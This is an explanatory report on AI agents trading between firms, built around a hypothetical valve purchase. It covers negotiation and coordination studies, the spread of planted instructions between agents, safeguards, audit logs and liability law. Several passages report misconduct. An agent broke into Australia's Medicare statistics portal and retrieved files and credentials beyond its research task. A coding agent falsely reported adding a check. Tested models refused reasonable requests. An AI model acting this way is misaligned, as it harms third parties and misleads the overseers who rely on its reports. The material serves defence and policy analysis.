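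Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so agents do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. The bidder who valued the item most won every time. The larger model bid its exact value in all 30 trials, but the smaller one did so only once. Marketplace operators therefore can't assume that agents will bid truthfully just because the rules reward it.

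In a third test, three agents tried to divide five jobs and succeeded only once in 24 attempts. The study did not pair different models or measure how much time the checks added. The checks can't detect a misleading argument in a correctly formatted message, and they would let through an offer to buy valves at $49.99.

### Choosing rules for the valve purchase

The manufacturer should enforce its $50 limit in the order system, where no message from the supplier can change it. It could also leave that number out of the agent's instructions and let the agent start with permission to pay up to $45, then request more if the negotiation stalls. If the agent reveals its starting limit, the supplier learns only about the $45. But the supplier might walk away before the agent gets permission to pay more, or might learn over several orders that waiting always raises the limit.

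The order system's replies can also reveal the limit. If it rejects $52 and $51 as "over budget" but accepts $50, the supplier has found the maximum. The system should send the reason for a rejection only to the manufacturer's staff.

Relying on instructions to keep the limit secret would be risky. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models on loyalty to the person they represent. Three failed more than half the time, mostly by refusing reasonable requests, such as summarizing that person's own notes. Extra rules and training reduced either leaks or unnecessary refusals but made the other worse. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate for customers. Liu similarly found that neither prompting nor a guard written in code substantially improved the one model tested with them.

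A marketplace can set rules that a single buyer can't impose. It could keep quotes sealed until a deadline and then show them in random order, so that replying quickly gives no advantage. The manufacturer can do much the same by having software collect the quotes before its agent reads them. Bansal and colleagues did not test this approach, but their results support it.

Conduct standards should distinguish bluffs about limits from false statements of fact. The American Bar Association's rules for lawyers generally treat claims about a client's limits as a normal part of negotiation. A marketplace could allow "I can't go below $47" but prohibit false claims about stock shortages or competing offers, which an auditor can check against records. Enforcing a ban on all misleading claims about limits would require the marketplace to know everyone's limits.

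Disclosing which model each agent runs on might help a firm notice that it is at a disadvantage, but it could also help a counterparty choose the tactics that work best against that model. Telling only the marketplace operator seems safer. The operator could publish average prices by model once it has enough sales, though it would still need a way to verify what participants report.

Reputation records could discourage lying by making later deals harder for firms that lie, as long as those firms can't return under a new name. Enforceable promises reduce the need to trust an agent's claims. When the sales agent says $46 is its lowest price for any customer, the supplier could promise to refund the difference if it sells the same valve for less within 30 days. The promise would have to be part of a binding order. Marketplaces should be careful with such clauses, though, because they can also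 help suppliers keep prices high.

The experiments provide much more evidence about some of these rules than others.

| Rule | Evidence from these experiments |
|---|---|
| Price limit outside the model | Liang and Xu's results show why weaker models need one, but they did not test it |
| Secret reservation price | Tested. Disclosure was very costly against Liu's program, while language models often failed to exploit it |
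| Conduct standards | Anthropic tested instructions on bargaining style, and Albayaydh and Zhao tested message rules. Neither tested a ban on false claims |
| Disclosure of the model | Not tested. Anthropic compared models but did not tell participants which one they had |
| Reputation records | Not tested. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' agents had no memory of earlier negotiations |
| Enforceable promises | Not tested |

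The manufacturer also needs to check its agent's results, because a disadvantage may be hard to notice in a single deal. It could alternate between two models for its monthly valve orders and compare the prices after adjusting for the cost of steel. If the average price is $44 with one model and $46 with the other, the difference comes to $800 a month, but the manufacturer would need many months of orders to rule out chance. Simulated negotiations against several suppliers' models would be faster but less realistic.

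## Testing agents together and limiting what spreads between them

A fair price doesn't help the manufacturer if the two agents enter different delivery dates, or if each leaves the freight booking to the other. The manufacturer could miss these failures however often it tests its purchasing agent alone, because they also depend on the sales agent. Reid and colleagues describe this as a joint evaluation gap, in which no single firm can test the whole system because it can't inspect the other firms' agents or simulate them accurately.

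### Agents that pass alone and fail together

The most detailed evidence comes from programming. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add one of two features to its own copy of the same code, and the two could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent had to add both features.

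Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as one agent working alone. In the later conference version, Khatua and colleagues also separately examined the tasks where each agent could add its own feature when working alone. On those tasks, the best models still failed about half the time when working together.

Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps. They reduced clashing edits but had no significant effect on success. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. In another, an agent promised to add a check and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures closely and attributed 42% to agents that disregarded what their partner had told them, 32% to broken or uncheckable promises and 26%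 to poor communication, such as unanswered questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a failure of the most common type, in which one agent warned that its partner's plan would cause a merge conflict and the partner replied that it would add the whole section anyway.

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop in a much simpler task. Two agents had to find a path through a maze six squares wide. Each had a map with about half the squares hidden, and both had to agree on every move. Almost all of the 32 models did worse working with a copy of themselves than working alone with both half-maps. In one failure, an agent gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) look the same either way, so neither agent noticed. For the same reason, the two firms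 in the valve purchase could miss a disagreement about what "delivery" means.

### Results on newer models

The size of the gap varies greatly between models. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed CooperBench results for GPT-5.5 and found that 183 of the 652 tasks were faulty. In one, the instructions used the name "compress" for a setting but the test used "compression", so an agent that followed the instructions failed.

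| GPT-5.5 agents | All 652 tasks | 469 tasks without known faults |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 55.5% | 66.3% |
| Two peers | 50.5% | 59.1% |
| Team with a lead agent | 61.8% | 74.4% |

Two peers still did worse than one agent, but the gap was much smaller than with GPT-5. With Claude Opus 4.6, however, one agent solved 26 of 47 sound tasks and two peers solved 13. None of these models is its maker's newest, so current agents may do better.

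The faulty tasks also make it harder to compare agents with people. Khatua and colleagues report that human pairs solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. If more than a quarter of all tasks were faulty, the human pairs probably worked on a set with fewer faults or guessed what the tests required.

Du and colleagues' system, Relic, lets agents propose working rules after repeated problems, and software then enforces the approved rules. Two Claude Opus 4.6 peers using Relic solved 28 of the 47 tasks, more than double the ordinary peers' score. A single agent solved 26, which is too close to show an advantage over working alone. In a separate test, new agents passed 25.4% of checks without inherited rules, 34.6% with the rules as text and 41.2% when software also enforced them.

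Better instructions can help too. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 32 puzzles that one agent could usually solve when it had all the information. When the information was split between two copies of the agent, the weakest models' success rate fell by about half. Sun and colleagues then told agents to make only claims they could trace to a source, ask for missing facts, combine both sides' information and recheck the answer. These instructions recovered about 38% of the loss, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points.

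A second agent can improve performance. In the simulated physical tasks of *MECoBench* (2026), most models did better with a partner on tasks that one agent could also do alone. But larger groups can lose this benefit. In *CoCoBench* (2026), average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. On a small set of 46 CooperBench tasks, it fell from 68.6% to 30.0%.

The manufacturer can't avoid the problem by giving one agent both jobs, because the supplier won't share its price floor and stock records. Trading was also among the hardest activities in *AgentWorld* (2026), where four models succeeded in 8% to 46% of trading tasks. The model that sent the most messages overall came third of the four.

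### Three ways to test

The firms can test their agents together, the manufacturer can build a stand-in for the supplier's agent, or the firms can start with a few small real orders.

| Method | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Joint test in a shared environment | Both firms' cooperation, and test copies of their order systems | Behaviour that changes when an agent recognizes a test |
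| Simulated counterparty | Only the manufacturer's own staff and software | Quirks of the supplier's real agent |
| Limited live trial | The supplier's consent, and money to cover mistakes | Rare failures, because there are few orders |

In a joint test, each firm can run its agent on its own servers and connect it to the shared environment, so neither has to reveal its agent's instructions. The test should use invented customers and price limits so that a leak doesn't expose real ones. Software should score each run by comparing the quantity, price, freight terms and delivery date in the two firms' order systems. An agent's own report of success is poor evidence, as the coding agent with the missing check showed. Each firm should also test its agent alone on the same kind of order, to distinguish a coordination problem from an agent that can't do its job.

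Simulation is easier to arrange, and the simplest stand-in is a copy of the manufacturer's own agent, but copies agree too easily. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the odds of disagreement were 40% lower in pairs running the same model. Two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini, each did better when paired with a copy of itself than when paired with the other.

A copy of an agent can also be a worse partner than the real counterparty. On Sun and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35 when paired with itself but 0.73 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0.87 with itself. The manufacturer should therefore simulate suppliers using models from several vendors and varied instructions, including some that make the supplier careless or dishonest.

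A live trial could consist of 20 orders for ten valves each, at no more than $500 an order. A person would approve every order, and the supplier would agree to accept cancellations. At most $10,000 in purchases would be at stake, and the agents would deal with real stock and real delays. But even if all 20 orders succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%. A trial this small makes sense as the last test.

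### The cost of testing every pair

Suppose ten firms trade with one another and each has three versions of its agent in use. The ten firms form 45 pairs, and each pair of firms has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of versions, which makes 405 version pairs. At 300 independent runs each, testing them all takes 121,500 runs. If a run costs 50 cents, the total is about $61,000.

If a version pair completes 300 runs without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* still consistent with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

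(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives a *p* of just under 1%. For a firm that places one order a month, this may be good enough. On a marketplace with 10,000 orders a month, it still allows nearly 100 failures a month. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs per pair, or 1.2 million in total.

The bound is also less reassuring across many pairs than for one. If all 405 pairs failed 1% of the time, about 20 of them would still complete 300 runs without a failure. The calculation also depends on the test orders resembling real ones. Running the same simple order 300 times reveals little about how the agents would handle urgent orders, substitutions or partial deliveries.

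Even 121,500 runs leave out some combinations. It can matter which agent speaks first. When o3 and GPT-4.1 mini solved mazes together, they scored 0.77 if o3 started and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. Sun and colleagues found a smaller difference in the other direction for GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano, so firms can't assume that the stronger model should start. Testing both orders doubles the number of runs. The valve purchase also involves a carrier, so agents would have to be tested in groups of three. Ten firms with three versions each form 3,240 such groups, which would need 972,000 runs.

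### Choosing pairs and deciding when to retest

The easiest way to reduce testing is to retire old versions. Keeping two versions per firm cuts the number of version pairs from 405 to 180, and keeping only one cuts it to 45.

Firms that need all three versions can test in two stages. They first run each of the 405 pairs 30 times (12,150 runs in total), which gives a 96% chance of exposing any given pair that fails 10% of the time. They then run the 40 most important pairs another 300 times each. The two stages take 24,150 runs, about a fifth of the full programme. Each of the other 365 pairs could still fail almost 10% of the time even after 30 clean runs, so these pairs should trade only in small amounts or with human approval.

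The most important pairs to test are those that handle the most money, take actions that are hard to reverse, or pass information to many other agents. Pairs that include an unfamiliar model also deserve priority. Sun and colleagues could predict fairly well which tasks would cause the most trouble for a model they had not tested, but not how large its losses would be. A firm can therefore use older results to choose difficult test orders, but it has to run the new model to find out how often that model fails.

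A new version from one firm has 27 possible counterparts among the other nine firms, so a complete retest takes 8,100 runs. If all ten firms release a new version every month, the total is 81,000 runs a month. The firms could instead run a short set of difficult orders after every change and save the full test for a new model, new tools or wider permissions. Changes to an agent's instructions should get at least the short test, because the four instructions that Sun and colleagues added changed results substantially.

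The manufacturer may not know when the supplier changes its agent, or when a vendor updates the model behind it. The supply agreement should require the supplier to give notice of such changes and to keep the old version available until the new one passes testing. After an incident, the firms should add the failed order to the test set.

### Errors, planted instructions and confidential data

Even well-tested agents can pass on something harmful. Suppose the sales agent says a valve can withstand 16 bar of pressure when the true limit is 10. The purchasing agent copies the figure into a parts list, and a customer's maintenance agent copies it from there. A fourth agent finds the same figure in three places and may take this as confirmation, although all three come from one mistake.

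Agents can also drop uncertainty when they pass information on. If the carrier's agent is only 60% sure of delivery by June 30 but reports "June 30", the purchasing agent may schedule a production run for July 1. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) analysed what agents lose when they exchange only their preferred actions. In one worked example, two agents hold three pieces of evidence between them. If they exchange only preferred actions, they fail to reach the decision the full evidence supports in one case out of four, whereas exchanging exact probabilities always leads them to it.

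The probabilities have to be accurate, though. When language models stated their own probabilities in the maze task, they often did no better than when they exchanged actions. Correcting the probabilities against past results consistently helped, and joint tests can supply the data for this. If the carrier's agent is right only 60% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure, the manufacturer should read its "90%" as 60%.

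Planted instructions are more dangerous than errors because someone designs them to cause harm. A language model receives its instructions and the text it works on in the same form, so it may obey a sentence in a supplier's document as if its principal had written it. In a prompt infection, the planted text also makes the agent pass that text on. Each firm may notice only something small, such as an unexpected request from one agent, while the instructions reach firms that have never dealt with the original source. The wording can change as the instructions spread, which makes copies harder to recognize.

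An infection grows when each infected agent infects, on average, more than one new agent. Suppose each infected agent sends the malicious text to ten others and one in five obeys it. Each then infects two more, and after five rounds 63 agents have obeyed, counting the first. If a filter reduces the share that obeys to one in twenty, each infected agent infects half an agent on average, and the outbreak ends after about two agents in total have obeyed. An imperfect filter can therefore stop an epidemic without protecting every firm. But if many firms use the same model and the same filter, a text that gets past the filter at one firm may get past it at all of them.

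Agents can leak confidential data even when no one is attacking them. The purchasing agent might tell one supplier what another has offered, or include a customer's name and address in a question about freight. The leaked data can't be taken back, just like the carrier's copy of the delivery schedule.

### What the Moltbook studies found

Moltbook, the social network for agents, gives some idea of how many planted instructions an agent may meet in public text. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment by Riegler and Gautam that documented 506 injection attempts there in 72 hours, about seven an hour. Sixty of them were duplicate posts by one participant. These counts don't show how many agents followed the instructions.

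*Agents in the Wild* (2026) draws on a public archive by the same two researchers, which contains 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments made by 27,269 agents over nine days. The paper detects attacks by matching patterns in the text. This can miss reworded instructions and flag posts that only discuss attacks, so its counts are approximate. The site also has dangers other than injection. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identifies 74 classes of malicious activity and profiles two spam campaigns.

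The number of participants is less certain than the number of posts. The figure of 1.5 million agents is the number of sign-ups Moltbook itself had reported by February 2, 2026, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). If only about 17,000 people were behind them, each had 88 accounts on average. Most of these accounts may never have posted, since the archive's 27,269 agents are less than 2% of the sign-ups. Still, an opinion that seems popular on the site may come from only a few people, as in a Sybil attack.

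Readers also couldn't be sure who had written a post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Another flaw let people edit existing posts without logging in, so a post that was harmless when a firm checked it could later contain planted instructions. A firm that checks outside text should save the checked copy and have its agent read that instead of the live page.

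Moltbook had no supply agreements and almost no barriers to entry, so we can infer little from its rate of attacks about messages from a supplier under contract. But the supplier's agent may read public sites, and whatever it picks up there can reach the purchasing agent through a trusted channel.

### Comparing safeguards

The manufacturer can **treat text from counterparties as data**. Reid and colleagues suggest passing untrusted text through a separate agent that rephrases it and has no permission to act. That agent could fill in a form with the price, quantity and delivery date, and the purchasing agent would see only the form. Even if planted instructions fool the first agent, it can't pay anyone or contact other firms. This doesn't catch a false value in a permitted field, such as "16 bar". A free-text comments field could also carry the instructions through, but removing it would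 stop the sales agent from explaining a substitution. Telling the purchasing agent to ignore instructions in outside text is weaker, because it relies on the same model that might be fooled.

**Marking the origin of information** means tagging each item with its source when it enters the system and keeping the tag as agents pass the item on. Software could then refuse any payment to a bank account that appears only in text from outside. Tags would also show that three copies of the pressure rating came from one source, and help staff find every order that relied on that rating. But a tag doesn't show whether a statement is true. When an agent summarizes ten documents, the software has to give the summary all ten tags or guess which ones matter. If it keeps all ten, nearly everything soon carries a warning, and staff may start to ignore the warnings. Tags also disappear if the next firm's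 software doesn't keep them.

With **separate memory for each counterparty**, the purchasing agent can't repeat one supplier's quote to another, because the quote isn't in its context. This fails if the agent can reach the same notes or files from both conversations. The agent can still reveal the manufacturer's own secrets, which it needs in every conversation. The quotes also still have to be compared. If a separate program does this and sets the agent a target of $44, the second supplier may guess that a rival offered about that much.

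**Placeholders** keep personal data away from the model. The purchasing agent writes "deliver to customer 17", and other software inserts the name and address only in the message to the carrier. Someone who tricks the agent into revealing all its data still can't get the address. However, a note that customer 17 runs the only dialysis clinic in a small town would still identify the customer. Placeholders also can't control what the carrier does with the real address, and they make some work harder. For example, the agent can't check whether an address is in the wrong country if it never receives the address.

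| Safeguard | Errors | Planted instructions | Confidential data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterparty text as data | Catches only badly formed values | Strong if the reading agent can't act | Little effect on ordinary leaks |
| Origin marks | Help trace and correct them | Can block actions that rest on outside text | Can block transfers if every system keeps the marks |
| Separate memory | Keeps some errors within one conversation | Keeps some instructions within one conversation | Protects one counterparty's data from another |
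| Placeholders | No effect | Limit what a tricked agent can reveal | Protect names, addresses and similar fields |

For the valve purchase, a form for incoming quotes and separate memory for each supplier seem worth having from the start, since both are simple to build and neither needs the supplier's help. Placeholders become important once orders contain customers' details. Origin marks are most useful when several firms agree to preserve them, so they suit a platform or a long-standing supply agreement better.

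The manufacturer should also check outgoing messages for confidential data and give the agent no more permissions than it needs, which limits the damage when other safeguards fail. Joint tests should include an agent that the testers have deliberately compromised, because testing each agent alone can't show how far an infection would spread. The tests should also run conversations as long as real ones, since some leaks may appear only after many messages. For example, testers could give the agent an invented quote of $43.17 from one supplier and then have it bargain with another for several days. If $43.17 turns up in a message to the second supplier, the agent's memories for the two suppliers are not separate.

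## Reconstructing failures and assigning liability

Even well-tested agents will sometimes fail together. If the valves arrive three days late, the firms have to work out why before anyone can decide who pays. Each firm may have a complete log of its own agent's actions and still not know the answer, because nobody can join the firms' logs. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain.

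*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies three reasons why failures that cross firms are hard to reconstruct. Firms log events in different formats, so investigators struggle to tell which entries belong together. An agent in the middle of a chain may shorten or drop the original instruction, so the last log shows an action without the human decision behind it. And one firm may have deleted its log by the time another starts to investigate. Many organizations struggle to trace even their own agents' actions. The paper cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which only 28% of organizations could trace these actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

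*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for keeping audit trails coherent. The manufacturer, the supplier and the carrier share no such layer. Sato's proposal has the same limitation, because one controller must sign every event. The three firms therefore have to agree on who will assemble a joint record, and each has to log events in a form that makes this possible.

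### A joint timeline for the late valves

Suppose the order now says that the valves must be at the manufacturer's warehouse by June 30, so nobody can argue about the meaning of "delivery". The supplier still owes the $500 daily penalty, unless the manufacturer or the carrier it booked caused the delay. The valves arrive on July 3. Together, the three logs show the following.

| Entry | Log | Time on that firm's clock | Event | Caused by |
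|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manufacturer | June 25, 09:00 | Purchasing agent books a truck for June 29 | The valve order |
| 2 | Carrier | June 25, 09:01 | Carrier's agent accepts the booking | Entry 1 |
| 3 | Carrier | June 26, 14:10 | Carrier's agent moves the collection to July 2 and tells both other agents | Not recorded |
| 4 | Supplier | June 26, 14:06 | Sales agent receives the new date | Entry 3 |
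| 5 | Supplier | June 29, 08:00 | Staff mark the valves as ready | The valve order |
| 6 | Carrier | July 2, 10:00 | Truck collects the valves | Entry 3 |
| 7 | Manufacturer | July 3, 11:30 | Valves arrive | Entry 6 |

The delay began with entry 3, but the table doesn't show why the carrier's agent changed the date. If the sales agent asked for more time, the supplier owes $1,500. If the purchasing agent asked, the manufacturer has no claim. If the carrier had no truck available, the manufacturer can seek compensation from the carrier. Entry 5 is only weak evidence in the supplier's favor, because the sales agent could have asked for a later date by mistake even though the valves were ready. Fault can't be decided without the message that led to entry 3.

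### Repairing the record

The first repair is a set of common identifiers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record for A2A exchanges with one identifier for the whole workflow, another for each task and a third for the task that called that one. The record also lists both agents, the authority used and the outcome. If all three firms used it, their entries would share one workflow identifier, and entry 3 would have a field for its cause. The carrier's software should block changes to a booking while that field is empty.

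The firms also need to put events in order without trusting each other's clocks. The supplier's clock is slow, so entry 4 seems to come four minutes before the message it records. Leslie Lamport solved this problem in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). Each participant keeps a counter, raises it by one at every event and attaches it to every message. On receiving a message, it sets

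new counter = max(own counter, counter on the message) + 1

If the carrier sends its message with counter 12 and the supplier's counter is at 7, the supplier records the receipt as 13. A receipt therefore always has a higher number than the sending. But a lower number doesn't prove that one event caused another, because only the identifiers record causes. For example, entry 5 would have a higher number than entry 3, even though the truck's lateness wasn't the reason the supplier packed the valves.

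Next, the firms need to be able to detect later changes to the logs. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents from different organizations, every log entry contains a hash of the entry before it, and the organization signs each entry. If the carrier rewrites entry 3 in July, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. But the carrier has its own signing key, so it could also rewrite and re-sign every later entry. The firms can detect this if they send each other their latest hash every evening. A rewritten log would then conflict with a hash that the other two firms received in June.

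The design stores the details of each request as a hash, which keeps confidential text out of the log. Someone must still keep the original text, or the firms will have nothing to compare with the hash. A plain hash also hides short values badly. A supplier could hash all 1,001 prices from $40.00 to $50.00 and see which one matches. Appending a long random number to the price before hashing prevents this.

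### What a signature proves

A signature on a log segment shows which participant vouched for its accuracy. It doesn't prove that the recorded actions happened, as Reid and colleagues note. The supplier can sign a false statement that the valves were ready on June 29, or leave out an embarrassing message before signing. But it can't easily change its account later, and a false signed record could support a fraud claim.

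*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* makes an exception for entries signed with stolen keys, which gives a firm that regrets an entry a reason to falsely claim its key was stolen. The supply agreement could make each firm responsible for everything signed with its key until it reports the theft. Bucci and Lu add that a record's value as evidence depends on both the cryptography and how an organization creates, protects and retains the record.

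The best way to check a signed record is to compare it with a record someone else made. If the purchasing agent asked for the later date, the carrier should have a request signed by the manufacturer. Gate cameras and the truck's location data can confirm physical events such as the collection.

When logs are missing, investigators can sometimes use the agents' output to reconstruct part of what happened. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports tests of IET, a method for working out which agent produced which part of a text. With four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. When all identity information was removed, it attributed the text to the right agent only 22% to 24% of the time, although other methods managed at most 4%. Accuracy that low might give an investigator a lead, but it would be a poor basis for assigning liability.

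### Claims outside a contract

The supply agreement covers the late valves, but agents can also harm people who have no contract with any of the firms. Suppose a customer relies on the sales agent's false 16 bar pressure rating, and a valve bursts at the customer's plant and injures a technician.

**Negligence.** The technician would have to show that a firm owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. The manufacturer might have been careless if it never compared the sales agent's figure with the data sheet. It can't excuse itself by showing that other firms are equally lax. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, tug owners were liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, even though tugs didn't generally carry them. Negligence is much less useful for purely financial losses. If valves arrive late and stop production at a company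 that buys from the manufacturer's customer, courts in common-law countries will usually reject that company's claim against the carrier.

**A principal's responsibility for its agent.** An employer is liable for harm that employees negligently cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Software isn't an employee and can't be negligent in law, so this rule doesn't directly apply, but courts can still hold the firm liable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions.

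Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. The manufacturer couldn't claim that its agent acted on its own, but it could argue that the supplier's agent provided a false figure that nobody could have recognized as false.

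The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

Several of its rules suit agents that interact. A court assessing a product must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with it, so a vendor may have to design for bad input from other firms' agents. A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the producer's liability to the victim. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses.

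The directive wouldn't help with the late delivery, because only natural persons can claim and it excludes purely financial losses. It also doesn't count information as a product, so in the technician's case lawyers could argue over whether the 16 bar figure came from defective software or was merely wrong information. A claim over the valve itself may be easier, since a valve sold with a false pressure limit is arguably defective. National law still governs negligence claims in the EU, because in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive that would have eased the burden of proof.

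**Shared liability.** Suppose a court sets the technician's damages at $100,000 and assigns 50% of the fault to the supplier, 30% to the manufacturer and 20% to a software vendor that has gone bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the technician can collect the full amount from the supplier, which then recovers what it can from the others. If each party owes only its own share, the technician loses the vendor's $20,000. The EU directive requires joint and several liability when several companies are liable for the same damage, while the rule in the United States varies by state.

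Shared liability usually requires proof against each contributor, but courts sometimes relax this. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, who couldn't prove whose shot had hit his eye. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that his shot hadn't caused the injury. The missing cause of entry 3 looks similar, but both hunters had been careless, while at least two of the three firms in the valve purchase may have done nothing wrong.

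### Who should pay when no single agent was at fault

The missing message could also turn out to contain no error. Suppose the carrier's agent asked when the warehouse was open, and the purchasing agent correctly replied that it could receive goods until July 3. The carrier's agent took this as permission to deliver later. The purchasing agent then filed the new date without checking it against the deadline. Each step seems defensible on its own. Legal scholars have proposed several ways to assign such losses.

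In a 2020 article on AI and *respondeat superior*, Anat Lior argues that principals should be strictly liable for their AI agents, as employers are for employees. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin similarly argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that a firm shouldn't owe a lower duty of care because it replaced a human with an AI. Holding the principal liable gives victims an obvious defendant and firms a reason to supervise their agents. But a firm may be unable to detect a flaw in a vendor's model. The rule also leaves open which principal should pay when three agents contributed to the harm.

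David Vladeck's *Machines Without Principals* (2014) suggests treating the companies behind an autonomous machine as a common enterprise and making them jointly liable, so that the victim doesn't have to work out what each one contributed. Vladeck was writing about the makers of driverless cars and their parts, who build one product together. A carrier that dealt with the supplier's agent for a single booking might reasonably object to paying for that agent's mistakes. Careful firms might also refuse to deal with small partners that could go bankrupt and leave them to pay the damages.

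Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) would place the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Here that could be the manufacturer, whose order system could have compared the two dates automatically. The rule encourages firms to take cheap precautions, but applying it requires the same detailed record that is often missing, and firms may not know in advance whose precaution a court will find cheapest.

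Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner, in *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), propose different rules for different risks. A principal would be liable for harm caused by its own agent. When many interconnected systems cause harm and nobody can tell which was responsible, a fund paid for by the industry would compensate victims without a long search for fault. The objection is that careful firms would subsidize careless ones unless the fund can charge firms with worse records more, which again requires attributing harm to particular firms.

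The most useful proposal for peers may come from an expert group that advised the European Commission in 2019. It recommended that if a party fails to keep or hand over logs it should have kept, the court should presume the missing information would have counted against it. The party could rebut the presumption with other evidence. Unlike the fund and joint liability, this rule gives each firm a reason to preserve evidence, though it could be harsh on a small firm that lost its data by accident.

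### The Medicare portal breach

Nobody can preserve evidence or claim compensation for an incident they don't know about. On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an experimental OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The agent found a way to run commands on the server and retrieve internal files. OpenAI has found no evidence that it accessed anyone's medical records.

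The portal belongs to Services Australia, a government agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to trace how the agency found out.

- **By August 12:** OpenAI's security team recorded the breach internally. It had been reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident.
- **September 10, 2:42 a.m.:** OpenAI sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public.
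- **September 11, 2:12 p.m.:** Services Australia's staff found the email during a daily check of that inbox.
- **September 15:** They confirmed that the vulnerability existed.
- **About September 19:** The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials, nine days after the email.

The email went out 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have removed nearly all of the delay after discovery, but not the up to 54 days before it. Shortening that earlier period requires monitoring. Logs also have to last, since a firm that deletes them after 30 days would have had none left from the breach to review.

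The notice was also partly wrong. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the later statement that Gibson reproduces lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologizes for the breach and concedes that the company should have responded better. In *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, White reports that chief strategy officer Jason Kwon told a parliamentary committee that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so contacted their technical counterparts. Kwon said that, in retrospect, reporting directly to government officials would have been more appropriate.

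The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's incident procedures work well for malicious attacks but weren't designed to recognize a novel incident like this one.

### Reporting duties in contracts and in law

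The manufacturer and the supplier can write a better procedure into their agreement. It could require each firm to phone a named person at the other within 24 hours of suspecting that its own agent acted without authority, call the event an incident, list the affected message identifiers and preserve its logs. The notice should separate what the firm knows from what it has yet to check, and the firm should have to correct it as the facts change. Reid and colleagues warn that without such a duty, other participants may each discover a spreading failure only when it reaches their own systems.

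But a contract protects only its parties, and OpenAI's agent reached the portal without an account. The law can also impose duties toward people outside a contract, but often in narrower circumstances.

| | Contractual duty | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The other firm | Often a regulator, and sometimes the people affected |
| What triggers it | Any event the firms choose | Events that the law defines, such as a breach of personal data |
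| Deadline | Whatever the firms agree | Ranges from hours to weeks |
| Penalty for silence | Damages or loss of the contract | Fines or other official action |

The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires operators of important services to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most capable AI models 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Both laws require reports to go to the authorities first, so neither guarantees that a firm will hear promptly when someone else's agent has entered its system.

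Australia's existing data-breach scheme also fits the Medicare case poorly, because it places the duty on the organization that holds the personal information, which here was the one that didn't know. Other laws may still apply. Privacy commissioner Carly Kind, whom White quotes, worries that AI companies "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already".

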